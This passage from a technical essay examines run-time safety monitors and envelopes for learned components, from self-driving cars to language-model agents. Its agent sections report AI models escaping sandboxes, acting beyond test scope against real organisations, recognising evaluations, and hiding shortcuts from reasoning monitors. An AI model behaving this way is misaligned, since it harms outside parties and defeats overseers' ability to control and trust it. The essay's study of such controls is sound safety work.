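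The problem is hard because training data may not show whether a new input belongs to a class the network knows. Suppose a camera records a large figure in a costume. In one town such figures are pedestrians, a known class, and in another they are advertising balloons, a class missing from the training data. If the training data from both towns is identical, a detector trained on it will give the same verdict in both and be wrong in one.

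Fang and colleagues add that some conditions of their theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that several negative results become positive under non-uniform rather than uniform learnability. In learning theory, uniform learnability generally means that one amount of data is enough for every case in a class of problems, while non-uniform learnability lets the amount depend on the case. A non-uniform guarantee is less useful to someone who has to approve a monitor, because the amount of data needed may depend on facts about the streets that nobody knows.

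### Component errors and harm

In the runway experiment, an image counted as an error if the network's outline of the runway matched the true one too loosely, even if a pilot would have found it good enough. Like other tests on recorded images, the experiment left out how errors build up or cancel out as the aircraft moves, so we cannot tell from a monitor's score how many accidents it would prevent.

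Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, used a measure even further from harm, a classifier's accuracy across a whole set of degraded images. They started with 4,110 images of speed-limit signs and a classifier that read 98% of them correctly. They made 25 degraded copies of the dataset, one for each combination of five levels of blur and five of haze, and measured the classifier's accuracy on each copy. They labelled every image in a copy "normal operation" if accuracy was at least 70%, "reduced speed" if it was between 40% and 70%, and "stop" if it was below 40%. They then trained a second network to predict the label from a single image.

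This monitor assigned the right label to 92% of test images. Always answering "normal operation" would have scored 60%, because 15 of the 25 copies had that label. The approach has an advantage for failures nobody has described, because its builders do not have to list the causes. Rain, spray and grease on the lens can all blur an image, and the monitor only has to recognise the blur. But it would give no warning about a sharp image of a sign with a misleading sticker.

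The 92% also makes the monitor look better than it is. The test images had the same kinds and levels of damage as the training images, and the team shuffled the degraded images before splitting them into training and test sets, so nearly every test sign also appeared in training at some other level of damage. And because each label describes a whole dataset, the classifier could misread up to 30% of the images that the monitor correctly labelled "normal operation". The experiment did not include the road or the traffic, which affect whether a misread sign causes harm. Vardal and colleagues note that one wrong output may not affect a vehicle, and suggest waiting for several risky images before giving a warning. That would reduce false alarms but delay the response.

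*System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* comes closer to measuring harm. Its monitor forecasts whether a simulated taxiing aircraft will stray more than 5 m from the runway centreline or turn more than 5° away from it, and whether a simulated car will stray more than 5 m from the centre of its track. It uses the network's recent outputs, the vehicle's recent deviations and conditions such as the weather to predict a range of deviations for the next three seconds, about the time a person needs to take over. It raises an alarm if a pessimistic forecast, which the true deviation should exceed only 0.5% of the time, crosses the limit.

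The best forecaster caught nearly all violations of the aircraft's distance limit, and 92% of its alarms were correct. For the heading limit, it caught 93%, but only 31% of its alarms were correct. For the car, the figures were 98.5% and 60.5%. A forecast took about two milliseconds.

These are violations by the whole machine, so they mean more than errors on single images. But the test was easier than real use in several ways. The researchers trained the forecaster on the earlier part of each run and tested it on the last fifth, so it was never tested on an entirely new run. In many runs, the aircraft followed an imaginary line more than 5 m from the real one. Predicting that an aircraft already outside the limit will still be outside in three seconds is much easier than predicting when it will leave. The simulator also supplied the true deviation, whereas a real aircraft would have to measure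 it.

Violations were also common. They occurred in the test portion of 52% of runs for the aircraft's distance, 22% for its heading and 34% for the car. If a real car had one violation in 1,000 hours, the same rate of false alarms in safe moments would make almost every alarm false.

### Calibrating the miss rate

Each of these monitors needs a threshold. Engineers often set it using normal data, for example by rejecting the most extreme 1% of ordinary images. This controls false alarms but does not measure how many failures the monitor misses. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can control misses if engineers calibrate it on failures. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) and *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) apply it to robots and vehicles.

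Suppose the monitor gives each situation a danger score. To hold the miss rate to *ε*, engineers do the following:

1. Collect *N* situations that people have labelled as failures.
2. Compute the monitor's score for each one and sort the scores from most to least alarming.
3. Calculate *k* = (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up to a whole number.
4. Use the *k*-th score as the threshold.
5. In operation, raise an alarm whenever a score is at least as alarming as the threshold.

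The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old failures and the new one is equally likely. The new failure's score is then equally likely to take any of the *N* + 1 places in the ranking. The monitor misses the failure only if its score comes after the *k*-th place, which happens with probability at most *ε*.

With 99 failures and *ε* = 1%, *k* is 99, so the threshold is the least alarming score in the collection. The monitor misses the next failure only if that failure scores as less alarming than all 99, and the chance of this is one in 100. With 98 failures, *k* is still 99, but there is no 99th score, so the monitor must raise an alarm all the time to keep the guarantee. Guaranteeing a miss rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 failures.

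Luo and colleagues also proved that a monitor relying only on the ranking of scores has a false alarm rate of at least 1 − (1 + *T*)*ε*, where *T* is the number of failures and *ε* is the target miss rate. An engineer who has 30 failures and wants a 1% miss rate must therefore accept alarms in at least 69% of safe situations.

The method needs no failure model. Its guarantee holds even if the score is poor, though a poor score causes more false alarms. Feldman and colleagues tested it on a simulated drone whose controller had no information about four obstacles and crashed in 52% of flights. They scored each state by how close it was to past failures and how far it was from past safe flights. They used 25 crashes and allowed a miss rate of 20%. The drone did not crash in 50 new flights with the warning system, but alarms were frequent.

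The conformal guarantee needs only 99 failures because it is an average over all the sets of failures the engineers might have collected, whereas showing 99% coverage with 95% confidence takes 299 hazards without a miss. For a score fixed in advance, a threshold set with 99 failures has a 37% chance of missing more than 1% of future ones and a 5% chance of missing more than 3%. Using the least alarming of 299 failures as the threshold would reduce the 37% to 5%.

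The guarantee also applies to each failure separately, so misses may cluster. Luo and colleagues consider this acceptable for a driver who will rarely face more than one collision, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet. In two sets of recorded traffic, they found little correlation between misses.

The method requires labelled failures that are exchangeable with future ones, and a component with poorly characterised failures does not supply them. Staged or simulated failures may not be exchangeable with future ones, and neither may failures from an earlier version of the component. For example, if a threshold was set using 99 cases of late braking and retraining then makes the network swerve, the threshold's guarantee no longer holds.

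Collecting failures on the road is feasible only if they are frequent. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 hours of driving, 1,000 test cars with safety drivers, running day and night, would collect 99 failures in about four days. If it occurs once in 100,000 hours, they would need more than a year, and the network, the season and the streets would probably change in that time. Luo and colleagues reply that engineers can collect a new set after such a change, since most of their experiments used only about 50 unsafe examples. But in their driving tests, "unsafe" meant that another road user was too close, which happens far more often than a crash.

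### Guarantees for a monitored network

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, propose a statistical guarantee for a network and its monitor together. They consider an absolute guarantee infeasible because the environment is too uncertain. They also doubt that any network for a real application could be perfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense, because its failures are too easy to find. A monitor could compensate by rejecting the network's doubtful decisions.

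Their monitor uses boxes of good and bad internal activity. They want to bound both the chance that a box's verdict is wrong for an input that falls inside it and how often future inputs will fall inside boxes that the monitor can classify confidently. Together, the bounds should support a statement such as "with 95% confidence, the network errs on at most 1% of inputs", but the team leaves how to combine them to future work.

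Even the first bound takes a lot of data. With Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools the team suggests, estimating a box's error rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 15,000 inputs in that box. An exact calculation needs only 299 if the monitor makes no errors on them. In both cases, the inputs must come from the conditions in which the system will operate, and engineers must not have used them to draw the box. A new kind of failure can produce activity inside a good box, and the bound accounts for such failures only if the data contain them about as often as they will occur in use. The bound applies to the rate of wrong decisions, so engineers would still have to work out how many of those lead to harm.

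### Has safety only moved to the monitor?

A developer complained to Heyn and colleagues that safety had moved from the model to the monitor, and added, "It should be the combination of the two that makes up safety." The objection is stronger when the monitor is itself a neural network, because its builders then have two components whose failures they cannot describe.

Deciding whether a network has read a speed sign correctly is about as hard as reading the sign. A monitor with an easier task, such as deciding whether the image is too blurred to trust, has to check a proxy for the danger, and the proxy may track the danger poorly. Monitors are usually defended on the grounds that they have a narrower task and can use different sensors. In the runway experiment, the operating-domain monitor had both advantages. Its task was the simplest, since it applied fixed rules, which engineers can verify,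 to data from sensors other than the camera. Yet the images it rejected were hardly more likely than the rest to contain errors.

Giving the monitor different sensors helps if they do not fail in the same situations as the component's. A sticker that fools a camera does not affect a laser's distance reading, though heavy fog may disrupt both. Monitors that use the network's confidence or internal activity lack this independence because they depend on the same image and weights. Engineers must also rebuild an internal-activity monitor whenever they retrain the network, since the old boxes describe the old network's neurons.

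The reply therefore holds when engineers can check the monitored property without solving the component's own task, when that property closely tracks the danger, and when the monitor's measurements stay reliable while the component fails. The car's braking rule largely meets these conditions for obstacles the laser can detect. None of the learned monitors described here has been shown to meet all of them.

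A learned monitor can still be useful if the car does not depend on it to prevent a crash. Suppose it slows the car gently from 50 to 30 km/h whenever the camera image looks unfamiliar. On a dry road, this cuts the stopping distance from 14 m to 5.5 m. If the network then steers the car towards a lorry 8 m away, the braking rule can stop the car in time, which it could not do at 50 km/h. A false alarm delays the passengers by a few seconds, and if the monitor misses an unfamiliar image, the braking rule still protects the car.

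## What changes when the component is a language-model agent?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by itself, reading files, running commands and sending requests to other software. Companies use such agents to write code and run computer systems. No equation describes the effects of a paragraph of text the way the braking equation describes a car. But part of the argument about the car still applies, because an agent also acts only through a limited set of channels, and an envelope that controls those channels does not need to predict what the model will write.

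### Limits that hold for any output

Developers often run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks it can reach. An operating system can refuse to open any file that is not on a list, and a firewall can refuse any connection to an unlisted address. These limits are exact because the computer that enforces them also keeps the records they refer to. It can look up whether a file is on the list, whereas a laser has to measure a distance and can get it wrong.

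Spending limits need more care, because a rented server goes on costing money after the envelope intervenes, much as a car keeps moving after the brakes engage. Let *B* be the budget, *S* the amount spent so far, *R* the hourly cost of the servers now running and *k* the hourly cost of a new one that the agent requests. Let *T* be the time until the next check plus the time it takes to shut everything down. The envelope grants the request only if

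*S* + (*R* + *k*)*T* ≤ *B*.

If the budget is $1,000, $900 is already spent, the current servers cost $40 an hour and *T* is two hours, the agent can add a server costing up to $10 an hour. If the inequality fails even without a new server, the envelope shuts the servers down. The proof is the same induction as for the car. It depends on the price list and the shutdown time, and it still holds after the developers replace the model. The fallback can still do harm, for example by taking a shop's website offline.

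The easiest way to limit irreversible actions is to make them reversible. If the storage system keeps deleted files for 30 days and the agent has no permission to shorten that period, people have 30 days to undo any deletion.

All of this requires the limits to actually be in force. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and later found the fourth in a set that the first search had missed. A proof that assumes the agent has no internet access is of little use to a developer who does not know which agents had it.

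In another case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deliberately gave agents internet access for a test of hacking skill. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, and resumed most testing after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) bases these changes on the principle that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Simplex is based on the same principle.

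### An agent that changes cloud infrastructure

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives two examples of what could go wrong when an agent maintains a company's cloud servers, databases, backups and access rules. In one, the agent has to fix a database connection that keeps timing out, and it opens the database to the whole internet. In the other, a backup disk is 95% full, and the agent clears a folder named "active" because it takes the word to mean backups still being written. The folder actually holds the only copies from which the company could restore its data.

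Both commands are valid, and the agent has permission to give them. Fixed rules could still catch the errors in these two examples, although He and Yu conclude that such rules cannot, because they take no account of the situation. A rule that no database may accept connections from the whole internet needs no knowledge of the situation, although it would occasionally block a change somebody wanted. A second rule could allow a deletion only if at least three tested restore points remain. The agent's misreading of "active" would then not matter, but the engineers would first have to make the storage system record which files are restore points.

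| Possible harm | Fixed rule | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Overspending | Refuse requests that could exceed the budget | Waste within the budget |
| Exposing a database to everyone | Refuse any connection rule that admits all addresses | Admitting the wrong partner company |
| Deleting the last good backup | Keep at least three tested restore points | Backups of data that was already corrupt |
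| Changing the live system instead of the test copy | Give the agent no access to the live system | Nothing, but the agent cannot repair the live system |
| Leaking customer data | Allow transfers only to listed destinations | Sending one customer's data to another customer on the list |
| Giving an employee too much access | Limit which permissions the agent can grant | Whether this employee should have this permission |
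| Responding to a fault with a needlessly drastic change | None | The whole harm |

Whether a change causes the harms in the last column depends on its context. The car's monitor compares two numbers, distance and speed, but nobody has defined a number that shows whether a repair is proportionate to a fault or whether an employee's request is legitimate. Zheng and colleagues recommend treating large models as assistants and having other software check their outputs wherever correctness can be formally specified. That recommendation doesn't cover the harms in the last column, because correctness there can't be formally specified.

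Fixed rules can still limit a harm that they cannot detect. If the agent can grant at most five permissions in any 24 hours, and each lapses after 24 hours unless a person confirms it, then at most five mistaken, unconfirmed permissions can be in force at once. This resembles slowing the car near parked vans. The limit helps little, however, if one of the five employees can copy the whole customer database in ten minutes.

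Engineers can also permit only a short list of operations, instead of forbidding the ones known to be dangerous. This blocks dangerous operations that nobody thought to forbid, but it also makes the agent less useful. For example, an agent that can only restart servers cannot repair much.

### Using another model as the monitor

For the remaining harms, someone or something has to judge what a change would do. He and Yu argue that human reviewers are too slow for this and approve carelessly after dozens of harmless requests an hour. They propose a panel of language models, which they call validators:

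1. The agent submits each change in a fixed format that lists the systems affected, the operations and the conditions that must still hold afterwards. It attaches a record of the measurements and reasoning behind the change.
2. The control software picks validators from different model families and gives each a role, such as security auditor or database administrator. They can read data but not change anything.
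3. Each validator votes. The software weights the votes by past reliability and demands stronger approval for changes that are far-reaching or hard to undo. Some roles have a veto.
4. A separate gate makes the change only if the votes are genuine and refer to this exact change, this evidence and the current state of the system.

Engineers can verify the gate in step 4 like any other small program. The judgement in step 3 remains heuristic, and He and Yu say they do not aim to prove it safe.

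In a prototype tested on 500 invented scenarios, a single validator approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, and the panel approved 0.3%, with a typical delay of 1.5 to 4 seconds. If an agent proposed one unsafe change a day, the single validator would approve more than one a week and the panel about one a year. However, the safety results exclude ambiguous scenarios, which are probably the ones where judgement matters most. The scenarios also reflect what the researchers expected to go wrong, so the 0.3% rate may not hold for the changes a particular agent proposes.

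The improvement also depends on the validators making different mistakes. If two validators each approve 18.5% of unsafe changes, the share that both approve is 3.4% if their errors are unrelated, 11% if the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and 18.5% if it is 1. He and Yu assume a correlation of up to 1 for models of the same family unless they have evidence that it is lower. Models from different families can still make the same mistakes, because they learn from much of the same text and, in this design, read the same evidence. If the agent relied on an outdated measurement, all the validators may accept it.

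### Several agents on one network

A change can also be acceptable alone but harmful in combination with another. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) reviews the control of mobile phone networks, where separate AI programs may manage radio signals, energy use and computing capacity. One program might switch off equipment to save energy while another is relying on it to carry more traffic. A monitor that checks the two decisions separately would approve both, because each is reasonable by itself.

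Operators can test a change on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network. Belter and Głąbowski point out that the simulation predicts the change's effects but does not determine whether to allow it. Existing safeguards for conflicts on open radio networks mostly follow fixed rules. They block some actions or restore earlier settings after performance has dropped.

Belter and Głąbowski propose recording the assumptions behind each approved decision and checking the decision again when one of them changes. If the energy program's approval was based on an assumption of light traffic, a surge would trigger a new check. The method works only for recorded assumptions. It is so far an outline with an initial formal model, and they list experimental evaluation among the open problems.

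### Violation rates in tests

Anthropic tests how often its models exceed their limits by running them in sandboxes it has deliberately weakened. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

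The rate fell by a factor of more than twelve between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, which were released about five months apart. An estimate based on the older model would be far too high for the newer one, and the next change could be an increase. Even an accurate new rate would not show that the envelope still stops the same share of violations, because coverage changed with training in the driving simulator.

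The rate also depends on what counts as a violation. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives agents routine tasks in a weakened sandbox and places something useful outside it. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but misbehaved there far less often than earlier models. Engineers estimating how often a real sandbox would have to stop an agent need the rate of reaching outside, because a later model might use the same access differently.

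O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures cut the rate at which the model reached outside its sandbox by up to 96%. They described the sandbox and its rules to the model and gave it a way to report weaknesses. These measures make hazards rarer, but unlike a file permission, they work only if the model responds to them.

### Agents that recognise a test

Statistical inferences from test results assume that the component behaves in tests as it does in use. For the car, the main worry was that the simulator might get the physics wrong. A language model can also reason about whether it is being tested, and may act differently if it concludes that it is.

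UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. Suppose developers run 3,000 tests of such a model and find no violations. The usual calculation gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the violation rate, with 95% confidence. But if the model considers that it might be in a test in 96% of the runs, only 120 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't, and the upper bound from those runs is 2.5%. Even that may be too optimistic, since a model can recognise a test without saying so in its written output.

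A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) discusses a measure closer to behaviour. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the 3.1% sandbox figure for the effect of test awareness.

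Suspecting a test can make a model behave better or worse. After the AISI incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed that nobody real was involved. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, because the suspicion may have caused it.

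Such incidents also affect how confident an assessor can be before testing begins. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raises the company's estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### Training that changes what the monitor reads

Developers can avoid the problem of test awareness by counting violations during real work, but then they need a monitor to detect those violations. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that language models now commonly review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. The reasoning is useful because it can reveal an intention before the agent acts. But in AISI's tests of new models, many of the properties that make such monitoring work are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

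Training can accidentally make a model less likely to mention the shortcuts it takes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but also applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

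A monitor that read the reasoning and caught every shortcut mentioned there would have gone from missing about one in nine shortcuts to missing more than one in three. Its developers would have received 61% fewer alarms and might have concluded that the model had improved. Google cites this episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Penalties for triggering a car's safety envelope carry the same risk.

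Such a policy is hard to follow. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident at the company. Anyone who relies on a monitor that reads reasoning therefore needs evidence about how the developers trained the model, as well as test results for the monitor.

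Part of the remedy is to compare the reasoning with records the model does not write. A sandbox can log every file the agent opens and every connection it attempts, whether or not the agent mentions them. Such a log would show that the cloud agent had granted an employee access to the payroll, but not whether the employee should have that access.

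## What evidence would justify relying on an envelope?

Before anyone relies on the 20 m rule, its developers have to convince somebody else, such as a regulator or insurer, that it is good enough. They would normally do this with an assurance case, which divides the claim that a system is safe enough into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, takes this approach. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies report, explains that every claim needs both evidence and reasoning.

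Suppose the developers claim that the car will have at most one serious accident in a million hours of driving on the town's dry streets at up to 50 km/h. The envelope's part of the argument needs six supporting claims.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Finding that would defeat it | Changes that reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking at 20 m prevents the harm the network would cause | The braking proof, and tests of this network with the envelope on | A common hazard that begins too close for the car to stop | Retraining, new streets |
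| The laser detects every obstacle and measures its distance closely enough | Track tests with many objects, surfaces and kinds of weather | An object that the laser misses | New or remounted laser, new streets, new season |
| The monitor orders braking whenever the reading is 20 m or less | A machine-checked proof of the compiled code, and timing measurements | A late or missing order | New code or processor, or new software sharing the processor |
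| Full braking stops the car from every permitted state | Brake tests with worn tyres, full loads and downhill slopes | A stop with less deceleration than the proof assumes | New brakes, tyres or vehicle weight, new streets |
| Needless braking does little harm | A log of when the rule would brake in ordinary traffic, and track tests with a car following | Needless stops that cause more harm than the rule prevents | Retraining, denser traffic |
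| The car stays in its operating domain | Tests of the speed limiter, the map limits and the sensor for wet roads | A trip in the rain that the car did not end | New town, new season, new domain sensor |

Four of these claims are false for the rule as written. The network can swerve towards a lorry 8 m away, the laser beam passes above low trailers, the rule brakes fully in slow queues, and nothing keeps the car off wet roads. Writing out the case reveals these failures before the car drives.

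The developers could fix much of this. The full braking inequality would remove most of the false alarms in queues, and a second laser at bumper height could detect low trailers. A limit of 30 km/h beside parked vehicles would let the car stop for a lorry 8 m away, and a wet-road sensor could end the trip when it rains. The rule would still fail if the car swerved toward something 4 m away, so the first claim also needs a measured coverage for this version of the network.

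Each repair needs its own evidence. Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that manhole covers can cause false radar reflections, so if the developers added radar instead of a second laser, they would have to test it over manhole covers. In their main example, automatic emergency braking, Rueß and Burton treat the braking itself as safety-critical because a mistaken stop could cause severe harm.

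### Three claims that share one margin

Different suppliers would probably test the laser, the monitor and the brakes, but all three share the 6 m of margin that the rule leaves on a dry road at 50 km/h. A part can use up half of that margin and still pass its own test.

| Departure from the assumed figures | Distance needed at 50 km/h |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 m |
| The laser reads up to 3 m too far | 17.0 m |
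| Braking begins up to 0.3 s after the car reaches the limit, instead of 0.1 s | 18.0 m |
| The brakes deliver 6.5 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² | 16.9 m |
| All three | 24.1 m |

The car can still stop in time with any one of these departures, but with all three it hits the obstacle at about 26 km/h. The safety case therefore has to divide the margin among the parts. An error of 1 m, a delay of 0.2 s and a deceleration of 7 m/s² would together require 18.8 m, which is within the available distance.

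Zheng and colleagues recommend recording such shares as contracts that state each part's assumptions and guarantees. If a new part satisfies the old contract, engineers may not have to verify the whole system again. This works well for brakes, because the rest of the case still holds if a new set delivers the same 7 m/s² of deceleration under the same conditions.

Contracts work less well for the network. A retrained network can send commands in the same format and within the same limits as before, and so satisfy any contract about its outputs, while swerving twice as often. To keep the measured coverage valid, a contract would have to hold constant the mix of hazards the network creates, and nobody knows how to guarantee that.

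### Keeping proof and calibration apart

Zheng and colleagues based their research agenda on discussions at Shonan Seminar No. 235, a meeting on testing and verifying systems that contain machine learning. They propose using proofs to establish a monitor's logic and tests to set the numbers that proofs cannot provide, such as how uncertain a measurement may become before a car should slow down. They stress that a threshold calibrated on test data is not a formal guarantee.

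The distinction matters because different changes invalidate the two kinds of evidence. A proof about the monitor's code remains valid until somebody changes the code or the machine it runs on, but the evidence for a calibrated threshold can become outdated when only the driving conditions change. Suppose the developers add the learned monitor that slows the car when the camera image looks unfamiliar, and tune it on summer images. By November, when the trees are bare and the sun is low, the car may still be safe, but the summer tests no longer show how many failures the monitor misses.

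For this reason, the agenda warns against merging proofs, test statistics and field records into one confidence score. But an assessor who uses conservative Bayesian inference needs a probability that the whole case is right. If each of the six claims has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that all six are true is at least 94%, however the doubts are related. To support 90% confidence this way, the doubts about the six claims must total at most 10%, or about 1.7% each. The assessor can calculate this figure and still keep a record of what each claim depends on, which the developers will need when something changes.

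### Assumptions that nobody can check before release

Even 98% confidence is hard to justify in advance for some claims. The National Academies found that machine-learning components rest on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment, particularly when a component must detect novelty or recognise that the system has left its operating domain.

Engineers usually test a novelty detector by holding back some kinds of object from its training and checking whether it flags them. For example, they might train it on cars, cyclists and pedestrians, then test it on horses. The result predicts how the detector will handle unexpected objects in use only if the held-back kinds are representative of them. But engineers can hold back only kinds they already know about, and they have no sample of unknown kinds to compare them with.

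A detector for the operating domain has a similar weakness, since testing it requires examples of every way the car could leave the domain. The National Academies consider this easier to deal with, because separate teams can each list those ways and collect data. Developers can also avoid part of the problem by using components that do not need to recognise anything, such as a speed limiter or a stored map. A sensor that detects water on the road is easier to test than a network that estimates from an image whether the road is slippery, though ice would need a different method.

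The report also concludes that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical methods discount rare events. It calls for redesigned components that keep a verified level of accuracy throughout the operating domain. Such components would help the car too, but engineers often use an envelope so that they don't have to verify the network's accuracy.

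### How much credit regulators give an envelope

Aviation regulators have begun to set out how far an envelope can make up for missing evidence about the component. In March 2024, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, issued guidance on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The guidance allows developers who cannot fully explain a network, or cannot meet every objective for showing that its training was sound, to monitor the network's output and hand over to a conventional backup, termed a safety net.

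EASA lets a safety net compensate for incomplete evidence about training and explainability, but not for gaps in the safety assessment or in security. Developers must include the safety net in the safety assessment, and may have to show that it is sufficiently independent of the network. EASA considers a safety net more likely to be necessary when the network has more authority or a more critical function, and it wants extra precautions until aviation has more experience with the technology.

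The envelope may excuse the developers from explaining why the network misreads an image, but they still have to work out what could happen to the aircraft when it does. This is demanding when the network's failures are poorly characterised.

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, compare EASA's approach with that of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Aviation assigns each piece of software or hardware an assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would not affect safety. EASA will at first accept machine learning only below levels A and B, and only if the developers trained it offline on labelled examples. It also does not lower a network's assurance level merely because the network is one part of a larger system.

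The FAA has proceeded case by case. It agreed with Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, on how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network qualified for level D, the lowest level that still requires assurance, because it only gives advice and a pilot makes the decision. It got no further relief for being a small part of other software, and having a pilot as a safeguard did not reduce the evidence required at level D.

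European and American committees are still writing a joint standard under two names, ED-324 and ARP6983. Its first edition will cover only levels C and D because the committees could not agree on guidance for A and B. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target, but the European committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. It also lists a supplement on reinforcement learning with a target of June 2027. The FAA has objected that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network, while it wants evidence about the finished network, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in input.

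EASA's rules are also changing. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft, open for comment until 12 August, that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human present, which is closer to the driverless car's situation.

Among other related standards, ASTM F3269 covers run-time assurance for aircraft, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise in road vehicles when nothing is broken, such as a trailer too low for a working laser to detect.

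The regulators' caution is consistent with the view of Hobbs and colleagues that run-time assurance adds to confidence in the main controller without replacing it. Some confidence in the controller is necessary even when the envelope has a proof, because the proof's assumptions may sometimes be false. Suppose one of them is false in one hour out of 1,000, and that any hazard the controller creates in such an hour ends in an accident. A controller that creates a hazard in one hour out of ten then causes an accident about once in 10,000 hours. One that does so in one hour out of 1,000 causes an accident about once in a million hours, which meets the developers' target.

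This assumes that the two events are unrelated, which is optimistic. Rain makes the road slippery and also blurs the camera image, so the network may create more hazards in the same conditions that make the braking assumption false. The developers therefore need evidence about how the network behaves when the envelope is weakest, which an average over ordinary driving does not provide.

### Evidence from the car in service

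Serious accidents are too rare to show quickly whether the safety case is right, but failures of its assumptions may be much more common. If an assumption fails once in 1,000 hours, a fleet of 100 cars running day and night will produce two or three examples a day. If accidents happen once in a million hours, the same fleet would take about 14 months to have one.

The fleet can test the braking proof's prediction that a car braking fully from 50 km/h for a stationary obstacle on a dry road should stop 6 to 8 m short of it. If the car stops only 4 m short, nobody is hurt, but at least one assumption was wrong. The car's records of deceleration and timing would show whether the brakes or a delay caused the difference. False alarms also have some value as evidence, because needless stops provide the same data about the brakes.

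An independent sensor has to check the laser's distance measurements. If the laser reads 3 m too far, the car starts braking 3 m late and stops about 3 m closer to the obstacle, but the laser still measures a gap of at least 6 m. Without the second sensor, the error would go unnoticed until it was large enough to cause a crash. The second sensor is also needed to detect objects that the laser misses altogether.

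Several other records bear directly on the six claims:

- Obstacles that first appear closer than the car's stopping distance show how often the braking proof does not apply.
- Near misses in which the monitor did not intervene are missed hazards that ended well by luck.
- Needless stops, together with the distance to the vehicle behind, indicate how much harm false alarms could do.
- Trips on wet roads or outside the mapped streets show whether the limits on the operating domain work.

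A count of interventions is hard to interpret. If it halves after an update, the network may be creating fewer hazards, or more of the kind that the monitor misses. Near misses recorded by a separate sensor can help distinguish the two. The developers have to decide in advance what counts as a near miss, because they may be tempted to tighten the definition when the numbers look bad.

EASA's 2024 guidance calls for this kind of continuous safety assessment, which uses operational data and in-service events to detect trends that may be eroding safety margins. EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants how they will detect degraded performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. Zheng and colleagues propose linking these records to the assurance case, so that the claims that depend on a failed assumption are marked. When the envelope intervenes,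 the people supervising the car should also be able to find out which assumption failed.

### When to verify again

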